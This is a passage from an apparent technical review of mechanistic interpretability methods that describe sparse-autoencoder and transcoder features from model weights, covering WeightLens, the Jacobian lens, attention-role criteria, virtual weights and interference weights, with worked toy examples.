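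It is less clear that coherent tokens are the reason. Ablation removes more when a feature is more active, and the pairs were matched only on decoder vector length. Each prompt was the one on which the semantic feature peaked, while the matched feature only had to be active there, so the semantic feature may often have made up much more of the stream regardless of its tokens. Matching the pairs on activation as well would settle this. The absolute changes also don't show how often ablation lowered the token's logit, as it should if the feature promotes the token.

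None of this tests the read scores. As Liu and Deng acknowledge, setting a feature to zero removes what it writes but doesn't show what activated it. Their evidence for the reading side is the judge's agreement, and the judge saw only token lists.

### Testing the read scores

The natural test of a read score is to give the model the token and see whether the feature fires. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, built this into a method called WeightLens, which describes transcoder features without a dataset or a second language model. It works through the layers from first to last, and treats each feature in three steps:

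1. It computes the read and write scores and keeps the outliers. In Gemma-2-2B these are tokens whose score is more than 4.5 standard deviations from the mean.
2. It multiplies the decoder vectors of all features in earlier layers by the feature's encoder vector. When an earlier feature has an unusually strong connection, the later one inherits its tokens as candidates.
3. It runs the model on each candidate token alone and keeps those that activate the feature.

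A simple program then merges different forms of a word, such as "plot" and "plots". The description can also include the tokens that the feature promotes, but WeightLens does not check those.

The second step matters because a feature often responds to a token through another feature. One feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B fires on forms of "all", but its highest read scores are for "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activate it. It responds to forms of "all" through a very strong connection from a feature in layer 18, whose read scores are highest for "All", "all" and "ALL". When the researchers traced the model's computation on "The team completed all", this connection was one of the two largest contributions to the layer-20 feature.

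Strong connections can also be accidental. The outlier threshold for connections is only three standard deviations, so if the strengths followed a normal distribution, about 22 of the 16,384 features in each earlier layer would exceed it by chance. For instance, a feature in layer 21 that fires on plant-dwelling insects has a strong connection from a feature related to questions and FAQ pages. Running the model on each candidate removes tokens introduced by such connections before later features can inherit them.

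WeightLens produced a validated description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. These shares aren't comparable with Liu and Deng's pass rates, because WeightLens checks whether a transcoder feature fires on at least one of its candidate tokens, while Liu and Deng check whether the top tokens of an SAE feature resemble each other. Still, both found that fewer features in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama are tied to tokens.

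Golimblevskaia and colleagues then compared weight-based descriptions of about 250 features per layer with descriptions based on activating text. The weight-based descriptions generally made it easier to write new text that activated the feature, but they were worse at covering everything the feature fires on. Neither kind of description matched the features' effects on the output well, perhaps because changing one transcoder feature rarely affects the output much.

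A validated token can be correct and still reveal little of what a feature does. One layer-3 feature in Gemma-2-2B fires on Python code that uses the plotting library matplotlib. WeightLens found that it also fires on the word "receptor", which turned out to be common in its activating text. The feature also inherited "plots" and "plotted" from an earlier feature, but neither word activates it alone, so the validation step discarded them. The resulting description included the incidental word "receptor" but omitted the words that hinted at the feature's main use.

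WeightLens runs the model, so it doesn't rely on the weights alone. But its inputs are single tokens from a finite vocabulary, and a researcher could go through all of them. The tokens don't have to come from a corpus, and the result doesn't depend on how often each one occurs in real text.

### Features that depend on context

Testing tokens one at a time misses features that need more than one token. Suppose an attention head in the three-token model copies the previous token's vector into the current position. After "apologize", the stream at "for" is then (0, 1) + (1, 0) = (1, 1). The feature's reading is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, and subtracting 0.5 leaves an activation of 0.5. The feature fires on "for" even though "for" has a read score of only 0.1 and would not activate it alone.

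The weights do contain the attention head that causes this. We could multiply the encoder vector by the head's output-value matrices to find which vectors at other positions would activate the feature if the head attended to them. But the size of the contribution also depends on how strongly the head attends to each position, which depends on what is at that position and at the feature's own position. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens already allows 2.5 billion pairs.

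WeightLens assumes that a token belongs in a feature's description only if it activates the feature regardless of context, so it deliberately leaves features with no such token undescribed. Layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B had the fewest describable features, even though only about six of its features are active at a time. Most of the layer's features respond to very specific patterns in context.

One of these features fires when the text refers back to something mentioned earlier, often with words such as "this", "former" or "latter". It depends on a relation between positions, which a list of tokens can't express. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found the pattern with a companion method, CircuitLens, which uses real text to trace contributions to a feature's activation through attention heads. The features that WeightLens can't describe are hard to interpret even with real text, and their activation-based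 descriptions also score poorly.

Write scores have a similar limitation. They show what a feature would do if its decoder vector reached the unembedding directly, but many features, especially in the middle of the model, presumably matter because later layers transform their output.

### The Jacobian lens

To include the later layers, one can measure how they respond to a small change. Gurnee and colleagues introduced a method for this, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). A Jacobian is a matrix of sensitivities. Here it gives the change in each coordinate of the final residual stream for a small change in each coordinate of the stream at an earlier layer. It differs from one prompt to the next, because attention and the MLP layers respond differently, so the method uses an average:

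J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average runs over every position t where the change could occur, over the same position and all later positions t′ where it could have an effect, and over 1,000 prompts from text like that used in pretraining. Each layer gets a single matrix. In the row notation used above, the write scores become

write scores = d·J_ℓᵀ·W_U

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity matrix, which leaves the decoder vector unchanged. A different matrix can change which token the feature promotes. For example, if the later layers of the three-token model swap the two coordinates on average, the decoder vector (0.2, 1.0) becomes (1.0, 0.2), and the feature promotes "apologize" instead of "for".

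Gurnee and colleagues mostly apply the lens to activations, but it also works on a fixed direction such as an SAE feature's decoder vector. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), for example, ranks the vocabulary by each token's inner product with the corrected direction and lists the highest and lowest tokens. The Jacobian lens and the logit lens agree closely in the last several layers. In earlier layers, the Jacobian lens gives interpretable tokens where the logit lens doesn't, but in roughly the first third of the model its results are also mostly noise.

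The directions it finds influence a model's output. In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They replaced the direction for the chosen item with the direction for another (for example, "soccer" with "rugby"). In 88% of trials, the new item moved into the model's top five answers.

They repeated this with vectors for whole concepts, extracted from the model's activations. They split each vector into a token part, built from a few of the lens's token directions, and a remainder. The token part held only 6–7% of a typical vector's variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. So the lens isolates a part of the representation that strongly affects what the model reports, but a list of promoted tokens doesn't describe the remainder, which is most of the representation.

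The Jacobian lens has only the weakest degree of independence from inputs. Its definition refers to no specific prompt, and once the matrices are computed, reading a new feature takes no further text. But a different collection of prompts could give different matrices. Gurnee and colleagues report that their qualitative results hold when they vary the number of prompts. This is reassuring about sampling error, but it doesn't show what would happen with another kind of text, such as only legal contracts or only code. The plain write scores don't depend on prompts, but using them means assuming that the later layers do nothing.

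According to *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026), averaging also favours directions whose effects are both large and consistent across contexts. The lens is therefore well suited to describing a feature that always promotes "for". A copying feature promotes a different word in each prompt, so it could have a large effect every time but barely show up in the average.

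## Defining a computational feature by its part in attention

About three quarters of the Gemma features that Liu and Deng examined fail at least one of their tests for a coherent token list, and the share is highest in the middle layers. These features may still have a specific function, such as influencing which positions an attention head attends to. Liu and Deng look for this function by multiplying decoder vectors by the next layer's query and key matrices. This gives a criterion for a computational feature that requires no text once the SAE has been trained.

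### From decoder vectors to attention scores

A head in layer L + 1 reads the residual stream that layer L leaves behind. If we replace that stream with its SAE reconstruction and treat normalisation as a fixed scale, the head's score for two positions splits into one term for each pair of features:

score ≈ Σ_i Σ_j z_i · z′_j · s_ij + bias terms

Here z_i is the activation of feature i at the current position, and z′_j is the activation of feature j at the position the head might attend to. The factor s_ij comes from the weights alone. If d_i is the decoder vector of feature i, and norm is the normalisation that layer L + 1 applies before attention, then

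q_i = norm(d_i)·W_Q

k_j = norm(d_j)·W_K

s_ij = q_i · k_j / √d_head

A high s_ij means that when feature i is active at the current position, the head attends more to positions where feature j is active. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) had already split attention scores at particular positions into dot products between dictionary features. Liu and Deng compute s_ij for every pair of features in the dictionary, or about 268 million scores per head for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

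A raw score doesn't show where the head looks, because a key that scores 5 gets almost no attention if another scores 12. Liu and Deng therefore apply a softmax to each feature's scores, as if the feature were choosing among all the features in the dictionary at once:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_m exp(s_im)

They use these simulated shares to define two roles:

- A query specialist is a feature whose ten largest shares add up to more than 0.95 in at least one head. When it is active, it directs nearly all of the simulated attention to a few keys.
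- A key hub is a feature for which the ten largest shares it receives average more than 0.25 in at least one head. Several query features direct attention to it.

The two definitions differ because the shares a query gives out must add up to 1, while the shares a key receives have no fixed total. Liu and Deng chose an average for key hubs so that one query could not qualify a key by itself. This works because no share exceeds 1 and the ten shares must total at least 2.5. But three queries that each give the key a share of 0.84 are enough, even if the other seven give it nothing.

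The percentage of features that qualify, averaged over layers, varies a lot with the model and the cut-off:

| Model | Query specialists, cut-off 0.95 | Query specialists, cut-off 0.25 | Key hubs, cut-off 0.25 | Key hubs, cut-off 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.54% | 68.98% | 2.90% | 14.16% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.82% | 79.73% | 6.15% | 27.31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.75% | 28.83% | 0.85% | 3.57% |

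Most features that qualify do so in only a few heads, and a layer with more heads gives each feature more chances.

### How the roles vary with depth

Liu and Deng found both roles at every depth in all three models. They also averaged each query feature's raw scores over all keys and added up the averages. In both Gemma models, these totals are negative in the early and late layers and strongly positive in the middle. This is the reverse of the U-shape for features with coherent token lists, so it seems to fit the idea that middle-layer features direct attention instead of predicting tokens.

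In Llama, the totals are negative in almost every layer, though their size also peaks in the middle layers. Liu and Deng reply that this need not be a contradiction, because adding the same number to all of a query's scores leaves the softmax unchanged. That is true, but it also undermines the Gemma result. The softmax ignores a query's average score over all keys, so a positive average doesn't show that a feature has more influence on where the head attends.

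A second pattern is more convincing. In both Gemma models, the numbers of query specialists and key hubs rise and fall with a period of two layers, which averaging over all layers hides. Gemma-2 alternates between layers whose heads attend only to a window of nearby tokens and layers whose heads attend to the whole text. Llama-3.1 has no such alternation, and its counts don't oscillate. The calculation includes no information about windows, so the difference must come from what the model or the SAEs learned.

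### Testing the roles with ablation

To test whether these features affect real attention, Liu and Deng set them to zero on prompts that strongly activate them. They ran 35 sweeps, each covering one role in one layer of Gemma-2-9B or Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 100 features per sweep. They matched each feature with another, as in their test of promoted tokens, but here the other feature meets neither definition in any head.

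For query specialists, they cut the prompt off where the feature peaks and measured how much removing the feature changed the attention from that position, in the head where the feature had qualified. For key hubs, they kept the rest of the prompt, since only later positions can attend back to the hub, and measured how much removing the feature changed the average attention its position receives from them.

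| | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Sweeps | 18 | 17 |
| Measure | KL divergence of the attention shares | Absolute change in average incoming attention |
| Median effect, by sweep | 0.010–0.246 | 0.0001–0.003 |
| Median ratio to the matched feature's effect | 43–2,161 | 9–37 |
| Pairs in which the effect exceeds the matched feature's | 93–100% | 88–98% |

The ratios are large partly because the matched features have almost no effect. In 16 of the 18 query sweeps, the median KL divergence was below 0.06. For scale, if a head splits its attention equally between two positions and removing a feature changes the split to 60/40, the divergence is about 0.02. So a typical query specialist shifts the head's attention but doesn't control it, even though its top ten keys hold over 95% of the simulated attention. The effects of key hubs look small partly because each is an average over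 later positions, typically 50 to 80 of them.

Liu and Deng again did not match the pairs on activation strength, so some of the gap may come from differences in how much of the residual stream each ablation removes. They also measured the effect in a head they chose because the specialist or hub qualified there.

The two measures also don't check whether attention changes in the direction the weights predict. If a query specialist's top keys include names, removing the specialist should reduce attention to names in particular, but the KL divergence only shows that attention moved. For key hubs, the definition predicts a drop in incoming attention, but the reported medians and ratios ignore the sign of the change. The tests therefore support the claim that the criterion finds features that affect attention in the selected head, but they don't test whether the simulated shares correctly identify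 what each feature makes the head attend to.

### Attention roles and token meaning

Liu and Deng checked how often a feature has both a coherent token list and a role in attention. They added up each feature's ten highest raw scores in every head, once as a query and once as a key. They then compared features that passed all three token tests with features that did not.

In both Gemma models, the features without coherent token lists had higher mean and median totals in most layers. The gap was widest among the highest totals, where features with coherent token lists were much less likely to rank in the top quarter across all layers. But the two distributions overlap substantially, so a feature with a coherent list of promoted tokens is less likely to have a strong role in attention but can still have one.

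Liu and Deng split Llama at layer 11, using write scores to classify features in later layers and read scores in earlier ones. The later layers gave results similar to Gemma's, but in the earlier layers, features that recognise particular tokens could have higher totals than the rest, as in layer 4. Liu and Deng suggest that recognising incoming tokens and preparing them for later use takes a lot of attention at the start of the model.

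This result is evidence against treating "semantic" and "computational" features as two separate kinds. An early Llama feature can respond to one word and also help a head attend to that word. The exact size of the relationship is uncertain, though, because the query totals again use raw scores. Adding 3 to all of a feature's scores would increase its total without changing the simulated attention.

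### What changes when features share the stream

The simulated softmax assumes that each feature is the whole residual stream at its position and that every feature in the dictionary is present somewhere in the text. These assumptions rarely hold in a real text.

An invented head with only four key features shows how much this can matter. Let k = 1, so a query specialist is a feature that gives over 95% of its attention to a single key, and suppose that its scores with the four keys are 6, 2, 1 and 0. The top key then receives

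e⁶ / (e⁶ + e² + e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 403.4 / 414.5 ≈ 0.97

and the feature qualifies. (These numbers are for illustration and are not measurements from any model.)

Now suppose each feature makes up half of the normalised stream at its position, and ignore the other half. The query and key vectors are then half as long, so the scores fall to a quarter of their old values: 1.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. The top key's share falls to 53%, and the feature no longer qualifies, although the keys still rank in the same order.

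The feature also fails with the original scores if the top key feature never appears in the same text as the query feature. The top key is then irrelevant to what the query feature does. Attention is divided among the keys scoring 2, 1 and 0, and the highest of these receives 67%.

Missing competing keys can also make a feature pass when it would otherwise fail. If four keys have scores of 6, 6, 1 and 0, the first two each get just under half of the attention and the feature fails. If those two keys never appear together, whichever one is present gets 99% and the feature passes.

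Liu and Deng acknowledge both assumptions. On normalisation, they say that measuring a feature's real share of the stream would require running the model on a corpus, so the method would no longer rely on weights alone. They instead tested whether normalising each decoder vector separately distorts the ranking of features, by comparing rankings with and without this normalisation in 128 heads of Gemma-2-9B. The average rank correlation in each layer was between 0.90 and 0.99 for queries and between 0.88 and 0.98 for keys.

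This is reassuring about the ranking, but neither version includes the other features that share the stream. The definitions also depend on more than rank. Dividing all the scores by four leaves every ranking unchanged, but in the example it reduced the top share from 97% to 53%.

They reply on co-occurrence that the simulation is strict, because a feature must outscore the entire dictionary when only a few hundred features might be active in practice. This is a fair point about rivals that never appear, but the criterion can also be too lenient if the highest-scoring keys are the ones that never appear. Real heads also attend to positions, not individual features, and the key vector at each position combines all the features active there. Two features with moderately high scores at one position could together outscore a single high-scoring feature at another.

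The cut-offs affect the depth profiles less than the totals. Liu and Deng call the cut-offs somewhat arbitrary, but report that the profiles keep their shape when the query cut-off is lowered to 0.25 and the key cut-off to 0.05. The number of qualifying features does change, as the table of percentages shows, so any statement that 54% of the features in Gemma-2-9B are query specialists needs to include the cut-off.

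### Why so few Llama features qualify

Only 9.75% of Llama features are query specialists, and Liu and Deng suggest several explanations. One is that the Llama dictionary has 32,768 features, twice as many as the Gemma dictionaries, so each feature competes with more others. This can account for only a small part of the gap. If the extra keys score like the existing ones, doubling the number of keys roughly halves the odds in favour of the top ten, for example from 19 to 1 (a share of 95%) to 9.5 to 1 (about 90%). But even with the cut-off lowered to 0.90, only 11.71% of Llama features qualify.

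Liu and Deng also suggest that a larger dictionary splits one feature into several with shorter decoder vectors, each of which would have a lower score. Their derivation leaves out normalisation, but their method normalises every decoder vector separately, so shorter vectors pointing in the same direction would get the same scores. Splitting could still affect the scores if the new features point in different directions.

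They also suggest that Llama may have more features that act on attention several layers later, an effect they did not measure. So it is unclear whether Llama's features really have less specialised roles in attention or whether the criterion suits Gemma's SAEs better.

### Distance between positions

The scores also omit the distance between tokens. Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1 use rotary position encoding, in which each head rotates pairs of entries in its query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position in the text. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the dot product of a query and a key then depends on their relative position, and that some pairs of entries rotate much faster than others.

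Liu and Deng's formula contains no rotation, so it gives the score for a distance of zero, when a position attends to itself. Suppose a query vector and a key vector both point along the first of two entries that rotate together by 1 radian per token. When the vectors are three tokens apart, their dot product is cos 3 ≈ −0.99 times its value at distance zero. The formula would then give a positive score for a pair of features whose actual score is negative. If the entries rotated by only 0.001 radians per token, the change over the same distance would be negligible. The size of the error therefore depends on which entries a head relies on.

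Liu and Deng don't discuss rotary encoding. The ablations used the real models, including the rotation, so the criterion still picks out features that affect attention. But the ablations didn't measure where the attention went, so they can't show that the top keys are correct at realistic distances. Computing s_ij separately for each distance would be one remedy that needs no text. Combining the results into one score per pair would require an assumption about how far apart the two features usually are.

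### Roles that the criterion does not measure

A feature can matter to a model without meeting either definition. For example, the MLP in layer L + 1 may read it, and the query and key matrices contain no information about that. The definitions can also miss features that attention heads read in later layers, as Liu and Deng acknowledge. One could apply the formula to the matrices of layer L + 5 instead, but the calculation would ignore whatever the intervening layers do to the feature.

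The criterion also covers only which tokens a head attends to, not what it copies from them. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) covered both in *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*. They trained an SAE on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 Small and described each output feature with rules about pairs of input features. In each rule, the query feature and key feature must have a high attention score. The key feature must also have a high value score, which measures how much it promotes the output feature once the head attends to it.

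One output feature in the first layer fires on "then" when "If" came earlier in the text. Among its pairs of input features, the key "If" has the highest value score (0.139), and the strongest query for that key is "then" (0.132). The rule is therefore "If … then", which Friedman and colleagues call a skip-gram rule because any number of tokens can come between the two words. GPT-2 stores position information in the residual stream, so the objection about rotation doesn't apply. Positions appear in the rules as ordinary features, such as one for position 69.

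The rules were tested by using them to predict whether an output feature is active on a piece of text. About 100 skip-gram rules described a majority of features well, though results were worse in later layers. The rules can be ranked by their weights, which requires no data. Ranking them by importance on a small training set found more of the activating text with fewer rules, but produced more false positives.

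They also found rules for suppression. A feature might promote "English" after "speaks" if a Canadian city came earlier in the text, but not if that city was Montreal. Suppose "speaks" has an attention score of 3 with "Vancouver" and 4 with "Montreal", and the two cities have value scores of 1 and −1. With only "Vancouver" present, the output is 1. With both present, the softmax gives "Vancouver" 27% of the attention and "Montreal" 73%, so the output is 0.27 − 0.73 = −0.46, which a ReLU sets to zero.

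Friedman and colleagues found suppressing features of this kind for over a quarter of the output features in the first layer. Liu and Deng's criterion might classify "Montreal" as a key hub but couldn't distinguish it from a feature that promotes "English". It would also miss a query feature that makes a head avoid one kind of position and treat all others alike, since that feature's attention would be spread over thousands of keys. Text that activates a feature is no better for finding suppression, because the feature doesn't fire in the suppressed cases.

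The criterion also assumes that a role belongs to a single head. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) questions this assumption. It replaces attention layers with a larger set of sparse components to address attention superposition, in which the functions of attention don't correspond to individual heads. The components include cleaner and more specific versions of known behaviours, such as continuing a repeated sequence. If a role is spread over several heads, a feature may fall below the cut-off in each one and still have a large combined effect.

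One can also decompose a head's queries and keys directly, without SAE features. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) look for small subspaces shared by queries and keys. The head's score is high when query and key features align within one of these subspaces. In that account, the basic unit is a match between a query and a key, and no single decoder vector has a role by itself.

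### Explaining attention on a given prompt

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) start from the same expansion into pairs of features but apply it to one prompt at a time. They multiply each pair's weight term by the two features' activations on that prompt and keep the bias terms and the SAE's reconstruction error, so the terms add up to the head's actual score for a given pair of positions. They also linearise normalisation around the prompt's actual residual stream, so they don't have to assume that each feature is present alone.

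In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Earlier work had shown that the model attends to the first "Sally" but not why. The expansion suggests that the heads involved combine a search for any name with a search for names of aunts and uncles. The researchers then reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only where these heads compute their attention scores. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

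The researchers had to intervene on 3–10% of the model's heads for this. They suspect that later heads compensate when one head stops attending to a position. Freezing the attention of the other heads cut the number needed by more than half. If later heads do compensate, removing a feature's real effect on one head may change the final output very little.

Bias terms also affect attention on these prompts. On a multiple-choice question, some heads attend to features that mark a correct answer, partly because of a constant term on the query side. With this term, they tend to attend to these features whatever the current position contains, and other features strengthen the tendency when the text requires a choice. Liu and Deng's matrix leaves out such constant terms, so a key feature that attracts attention mainly through them could fail to qualify as a key hub, even though every query attends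 to it more.

When Haiku checks whether a banana is yellow, some heads attend more strongly to "banana" if the stated colour fits, and others if it doesn't. A "yellow" feature on the query side raises the score for "banana" in the first group and lowers it in the second, while a "red" feature does the reverse. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' queries flipped the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". The effect of "yellow" depends on the other feature and on the head, so a single label such as "query specialist" would convey very little about it.

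This method explains the score for a pair of positions but not why that score was higher than the others, and the researchers still have to search by hand for features that reduce attention. The explanation also covers only the prompt they chose, and they don't expect a head to play the same role on all text. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a tool for examining heads, modelled on displays of how features activate across the full data distribution.

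Kamath and colleagues did find one property of the colour-checking heads without using prompts or features. For each head, they computed the eigenvalues of the matrix that combines its query and key weights. A direction present at both positions raises the attention score if its eigenvalue is positive and lowers it if its eigenvalue is negative. The eigenvalues are mostly positive for heads that attend when the two sides agree and mostly negative for heads that attend when they don't. However, the eigenvalues describe a whole head, and the researchers knew which heads to examine because they had traced them on prompts about bananas.

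## Defining a feature by its connections to other features

Directing attention is only one way for a feature to affect the rest of the model. A more general approach defines a feature by all its connections, including the earlier features that switch it on or off and the later features and output tokens that it promotes or suppresses. This fits Olah's comparison of features to variables, since a variable's meaning depends on how the rest of the program uses it. The connections have to be global, meaning they belong to the whole model and not to one prompt.

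Defining features by their connections to each other can be circular. If we define feature A by its connection to feature B, and B by its connection to A, we learn nothing about either. But a transformer's tokens and logits have known meanings, so we can learn something about the features along a chain of connections that starts or ends at one of them.

### From one transcoder feature to another

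SAE features don't provide global connections across an MLP layer, because the strength of each connection depends on which of the MLP's neurons are active and so changes from prompt to prompt. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of an SAE feature for Polish surnames that helps activate a second feature on the far side of an MLP. Seeing this on one prompt doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the second feature, or whether the second feature would stay inactive on other prompts where the Polish surname feature is active.

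A transcoder avoids this by replacing the MLP. Let j be a feature in a later layer, with encoder vector e_j. Its activation z_j is the ReLU of h·e_j plus a bias, where h is the residual stream that its layer's MLP reads. Since earlier parts of the model build up h by addition, h·e_j has one term for each of those parts. For an earlier MLP layer, we can substitute the transcoder's approximation of its output, which is a sum of decoder vectors d_i, each multiplied by its feature's activation z_i. Leaving out a constant, this gives

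(MLP output)·e_j ≈ Σ_i z_i · (d_i·e_j)

Feature i therefore contributes z_i · V_ij to feature j, where V_ij = d_i·e_j is the virtual weight between them. The activation z_i depends on the input, but the virtual weight does not, because the vectors d_i and e_j are fixed once the transcoders are trained.

For example, the feature that fires on "apologize" in the three-token model has the decoder vector (0.2, 1.0). If a later feature has the encoder vector (0.5, 0.5), the virtual weight is 0.2 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.6. On "apologize", the first feature is active at 0.4, so it adds 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 to the later feature's input. The activation may differ on other text, but the virtual weight is still 0.6.

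The derivation assumes that the transcoder is accurate and that feature j is active, since otherwise the ReLU sets the feature's output to zero. It also treats normalisation as multiplication by a constant, which Dunefsky and colleagues estimate from activations. It covers only features at the same position in the text. For a feature at another position, the virtual weight includes an attention head's output-value matrices, and the contribution also depends on how strongly the head attends to that position.

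### Identifying a feature without seeing its text

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much a feature's connections reveal about it by trying to identify features in the ninth layer of GPT-2 Small without looking at any text that activates them. They could use the weights, and they could run the model on prompts and record activations as long as they knew each prompt only by its number.

The researchers traced what had contributed to one feature's activation on a prompt where it was highly active. At the current position, the contributions came from first-layer features whose read scores were highest for semicolons. At earlier positions, they came from features for an opening bracket and for years such as 1973, and from a seventh-layer feature. The strongest virtual weights into that seventh-layer feature came from two first-layer features, one for endings such as "kowski" and "chenko" and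 one for English surnames such as "Burnett", so the researchers took it to be a surname feature. They guessed that the original feature fires on semicolons inside citations, and its top activating text did include "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

Only part of this impressive result came from the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues used virtual weights to identify the surname feature, but they used activations on the hidden prompt to decide which connections to follow. First-layer features also tend to respond to single tokens, so knowing which ones are active is almost enough to reconstruct the text. The researchers recognised this and ran six further studies in which they could not use first-layer activations from the prompts.

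They also studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Earlier work had traced this ability to the MLP in layer 10, which gets information from a head in layer 9. Many of the first-layer features with the strongest weights through that head to the relevant layer-10 features had two-digit numbers as their top tokens. Only 100 of the more than 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are two-digit numbers, so this is unlikely to be chance. But the researchers already knew which head and layer to examine.

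### Interference weights

Without such a lead, virtual weights are harder to interpret, because every feature has one with every later feature, including unrelated ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, computed virtual weights for the cross-layer transcoder of an 18-layer model. A cross-layer feature writes to several layers, so they summed its decoder vectors for all the layers before the target feature and took the dot product of that sum with the target's encoder vector. They listed the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games, and many of the connected features were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

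The five features from the background example show how this happens. They lie in two dimensions, 72 degrees apart, and the network's task is to output each feature unchanged. The intended circuit therefore connects each feature only to itself, with a weight of 1. The virtual weights are the dot products of the five directions:

| From / to | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
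| 2 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| 4 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 |

Only five of the 25 weights belong to the intended circuit. The other 20 are interference weights, which exist only because the features share dimensions. Someone who didn't know the task would probably conclude from them that feature 1 strongly inhibits features 3 and 4 and mildly excites features 2 and 5.

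Finding better features would not remove them, since these five directions are already the correct features. All the information passes through two dimensions, so the table of virtual weights has rank at most 2. The intended table, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, has rank 5, so no choice of directions can produce it.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this weight superposition. They wrote the note as an informal report of early experiments and asked readers to treat all of its claims with low confidence. It considers two ways to define an interference weight:

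- One compares each virtual weight with an ideal weight, roughly the one we would get by training the connections between features directly, without forcing them through fewer dimensions. The interference is the difference between the two.
- The other removes one virtual weight at a time and measures the change in the model's loss, ΔL = (loss without the weight) − (loss with it). A weight is real if removing it makes the loss clearly worse, and interference otherwise.

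We can apply both definitions to the five features. Suppose the bias is −0.31, as before, and at most two features are active at once, each at strength 1. The ideal weight between any two different features is 0, so by the ideal-weight definition every weight of 0.31 or −0.81 is interference.

Whether a weight is harmful under the loss definition depends on which features occur together. The weight of −0.81 from feature 1 to feature 3 is irrelevant if the two never fire together. If they ever do, the weight is harmful, because removing it would raise the output for feature 3 from 0 to 0.69.

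The weight of 0.31 from feature 1 to feature 2 is harder to classify. When features 1 and 2 are both active, it cancels the bias and makes the output for feature 2 exactly 1. When features 1 and 3 are both active, it helps produce a false reading of 0.31 for feature 2. Removing the weight would increase the squared error by about 0.096 in the first case and reduce it by the same amount in the second. So the weight is useful if feature 1 appears more often with feature 2 than with feature 3, and interference if feature 1 appears more often with feature 3.

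Both definitions need data, either to train the ideal weights or to measure the loss. Applying them to every pair of features in a large model would also take far too much compute.

### Telling real weights from interference

Olah and colleagues used a toy model, where the correct circuit is known, to see what interference looks like. They trained a network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, trained it again from a different random seed, and compared each virtual weight in the two versions. The real weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights in one version were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more structured but still disagreed.

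This suggests testing real models by training each one twice and keeping the connections that recur. Anthropic researchers saw a similar pattern in 2023 when they compared the connections from features to output tokens in two one-layer language models. However, applying the test to a language model would first require matching the features of the two versions, and training a large model twice is expensive.

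Ignoring small weights doesn't separate real weights from interference weights if the two overlap in size, as they seemed to in the 2023 study for a feature that fires on base64, a way of encoding data as text. To reproduce the overlap, Olah and colleagues used a harder task with 128 features in 16 dimensions, in which the intended circuit connects some features to others. They found settings that matched the real model's behaviour, but the match disappeared when they trained the network to convergence.

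They then tested ways to score connections that take less compute than measuring the loss. These use the size of a connection's virtual weight, how often it has any effect, or its average effect on the target feature, with or without extra importance for strongly active targets. A weight counted as real if removing it increased the loss by more than 0.0001. For each score, they plotted precision (the share of selected weights that are real) against recall (the share of real weights selected). When they replaced recall with the total loss effect of the selected weights, they described the result as much more promising. That makes sense if the real weights the scores miss mostly have little effect on the loss.

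However, the total adds up effects measured one weight at a time, and weights can interact. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) raises this objection in a later test on the same kind of toy model, with a table of 128 × 128 virtual weights. It uses training to learn which weights to keep and measures the loss after setting all the others to zero together. This method separated interference from real weights better than the other methods did. At some settings the pruned network had a lower loss than the original, so removing interference can improve a model, at least a very small one.

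A different toy experiment helps explain why some interference weights are so large. Olah and colleagues trained a network on two sets of 100 features, where features from different sets never fired together. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within each set and included very large negative values. We should expect this, since training applies no pressure to reduce an overlap between two features if the overlap never causes an error. The strongest connections in a model may therefore join features that never fire together.

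### Whether interference can be ignored

Interference weights affect what the network does when the features they connect are active together. According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), an attacker can exploit this with inputs that activate combinations of features never found in natural data. A description that omits these weights could therefore be accurate for ordinary inputs but wrong for adversarial ones.

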